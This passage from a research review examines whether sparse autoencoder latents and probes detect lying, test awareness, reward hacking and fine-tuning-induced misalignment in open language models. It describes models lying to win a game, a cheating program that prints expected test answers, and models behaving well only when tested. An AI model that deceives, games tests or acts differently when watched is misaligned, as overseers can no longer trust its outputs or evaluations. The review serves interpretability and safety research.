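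Ma and colleagues' own steering test does little to settle the matter. They steered Gemma 3 12B with three latents and describe the changes as minimal, but steering with one of them reduced accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%. A drop that large suggests that the steering damaged the model, so the result is weak evidence about what the latent represents.

The standard for a genuine latent is also very strict. The Gemma Scope latent for living rooms, which didn't fire on the French phrase, would fail the paraphrasing test if translation counted as a paraphrase. It would be useful to know how many latents for ordinary concepts pass the same tests. Pieces of 64 tokens may also be too short to contain much reasoning, and an inserted "wait" may really make a passage sound hesitant.

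Still, the evidence favours Ma and colleagues on the question that matters most to users of the suites. A latent that separates reasoning from other text isn't reliable evidence that a model is reasoning. Some latents may help to control how a reasoning model works through a problem, even if they don't represent reasoning itself. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many latents, which neither study tested.

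### Do deception latents fire when a model lies?

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models with a game in which lying is the easiest way to win. They gave each model the record of five rounds and told it that it was the secret leader of one party. The other players then asked which party it belonged to. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. Every model lied at least once, though the number of trials per model ranged from two to 30.

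In Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents, the latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate on most of the lies Gemma 2 told in a game. The only one that activated reliably was labelled as secrecy in interactions, and that may reflect the game's instructions, which repeatedly mention secret roles and loyalties.

The most likely explanation is that the labels describe a text's topic, so a latent labelled "deception" may respond to stories about betrayal. A model that lies well produces text that looks honest, such as a promise of open government. Searching by label therefore tends to miss latents for lying, if the SAE has any. The researchers also tested some examples from an earlier study of GPT-4 in which an AI stock trader hid its use of inside information. In those examples Gemma was processing another model's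 lie, which may involve different latents from generating one.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering with more than 100 latents from Goodfire's SAE. In a version of the game with snails and slugs, the model kept claiming to be a snail whether they turned deception latents fully down or fully up. Turning down a latent about bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

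There were three exceptions. Turning down three latents together occasionally prevented the lie but made the output much less coherent. Turning up a latent labelled as linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions. Turning up one about people falling for trickery made the model lie in response to prompts that normally got honest answers, which suggests that at least one latent has some influence on lying.

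In another experiment, the team used 149 prompts that invited a model to trade on inside information. Unlabelled latent activations separated trades from refusals. For the 8B model, the most useful latents represented subjects such as securities regulation and code for executing trades. They may therefore show whether a trade took place, which is easier to detect than dishonesty. The 70B model and its SAE may also be mismatched, because the paper cites a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B, while Goodfire trained its SAE on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. DeLeeuw and colleagues had no computing budget and call all of these findings preliminary.

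### Is the information missing from the SAE?

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probes on Gemma Scope latents with probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B. It trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie.

One version of the probe reads the activations after an added question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The table gives its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. The last two columns give an optimistic upper limit, from a probe that reads activations at the same position but was trained on half of the test set.

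| Kind of lie | DolusChat, raw | DolusChat, SAE | Same kind of lie, raw | Same kind of lie, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows an instruction to give a false account of itself | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A model trained to keep a secret denies knowing the user's gender | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The model gives a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
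| The model denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE kept nearly all the information in the raw activations, so a gap in the dictionary can't explain the poor results. The probes failed because what they learned from one kind of lie didn't carry over to another. Ordinary probes that averaged over the whole response did little better. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the usual linear probe scored 0.35 on raw activations and 0.31 on latents, so it tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

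Moustafa and colleagues say they used layer 31, but Gemma Scope has no SAE for that layer of the 27B model, so this needs checking before anyone relies on the comparison. If they used an SAE trained on a different layer from the one the activations came from, a matching SAE might do better. They also didn't test whether the small differences were statistically significant.

These results suggest that anyone using a released SAE to detect lies should collect examples of the particular kind of lie, as they would for a probe. A single "deception" latent may not exist, and if models represent denying knowledge quite differently from inventing a fact, further SAE training would not create one.

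### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well only during tests. The clearest case so far comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that outside researchers can't study with an SAE.

Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B are good candidates for similar work because each has a public SAE and a public natural language autoencoder. A researcher would first need to show that the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. Without that evidence, finding a latent for tests would prove little. Web text is full of exams and software tests, so an SAE is bound to have latents for them.

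The next step would be to test whether the latent tracks the format of a test or the model's belief that it is being tested. The researcher could compare the latent's activations on exam-style questions from real users and on evaluations written to look like casual requests, then turn the latent down and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the latent fires on every multiple-choice question and turning it down doesn't change behaviour, it probably just represents multiple-choice questions.

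### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. In AuditBench, Goodfire's SAE didn't help the investigating agent discover that researchers had trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to reward hack.

Even an SAE trained on the cheating model would have difficulty learning latents for cheating. A line of code that returns the number 42 may be a cheat or a correct answer, depending on instructions and test cases thousands of tokens earlier. A latent that distinguishes the two would have to represent a relation between distant parts of the text, and training on short documents provides few examples of such relations.

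The unofficial code-trained SAEs for Qwen3.8-27B look promising, but they work less well on the model's written reasoning, where an intention to cheat might first appear. A better training set would be complete attempts at programming tasks, both honest and dishonest, by the model under study.

### Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere. A model that learns to write insecure code, for instance, may start giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers can fine-tune any open-weight model this way, so they can choose one that already has a full suite, but the suite may not fit the model after fine-tuning.

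An SAE trained on the original model should still fit the fine-tuned model if fine-tuning mainly strengthens concepts the model already had, such as a cruel character from fiction. Ferrando and colleagues found this kind of reuse in Gemma's refusals. If fine-tuning creates new directions, as Galichin and colleagues found for reasoning, the old SAE will miss them. The first possibility seems more likely for a narrow fine-tune, which is much less extensive than reasoning training, but a researcher should check.

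One check is to compare FVU on the same text before and after fine-tuning. A sharp rise would suggest new directions, but a rare concept could be missed even if the rise is small. Another check is to continue training the SAE on the altered model and see which latents change most. Galichin and colleagues used about 300 million tokens per stage of this training. For an 8B model and existing text, each stage would cost about $11 of compute at the mid-October price of an H100.

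### Long agentic tasks

Both causes of missing behaviours apply to agents that work for hours with tools. Kimi K3, which scores close to the best closed models, has no known SAE. The models with suites are weaker, so they may lose track of a long task before they show the planning or concealment that researchers want to study.

The dictionaries are also poorly suited to such work. In a 200,000-token record of an agent's actions, the first 1,024 tokens are about 0.5% of the text, and even the 8,192 tokens in the Llama Scope test are 4%. An SAE with an L0 of 100 would produce 20 million latent activations at one layer, too many to read. Researchers would need to rank or group them, and a method that favours rare latents could easily fill the list with latents that respond to incidental details of a particular file or web page.

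A practical start would be to have Gemma 3 27B carry out shorter tasks and measure FVU separately on its plans, its tool calls and the results it reads. If FVU is much higher on one of these than on ordinary chat, further training should concentrate on it. DeLeeuw and colleagues' insider-trading prompts are closer to this setting than the party game is, but they involve one decision rather than a long series.

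### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Much of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave, because an investigator who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the tool failed or there was nothing to find.

The objection to testing with planted behaviours is that they may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. Narrow training can make a behaviour too easy to find, as it did with the first secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, while a behaviour that emerges gradually during months of varied training might leave fewer traces. A planted behaviour can also be harder to detect, because it is added after the SAE is trained, while a natural one may already be present during that training.

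The study by Moustafa and colleagues allows a rough comparison of planted and natural lies. In Mistral Small, a 24B model, probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie detected it perfectly when an instruction or special training had made the model lie. On wrong answers in a harmful context, which nobody had trained the model to give, the AUROC was 0.82 at the deeper of two layers. Probes on Gemma 2 27B also did worst on those wrong answers, but they detected the planted secret slightly less well than the denials of hazardous knowledge. So planted lies are sometimes easier to detect, but four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the labels for natural lies may contain more mistakes.

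The party game is an intermediate case. Nobody trained the models to lie, but the prompt included instructions to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so they may have lied out of obedience or as role-play. A more natural test would give a model an ordinary task with an opportunity to deceive and no instruction to win at any cost. Researchers would have to run it many times to collect enough lies, and they would need an independent way to establish that the model knew the truth.
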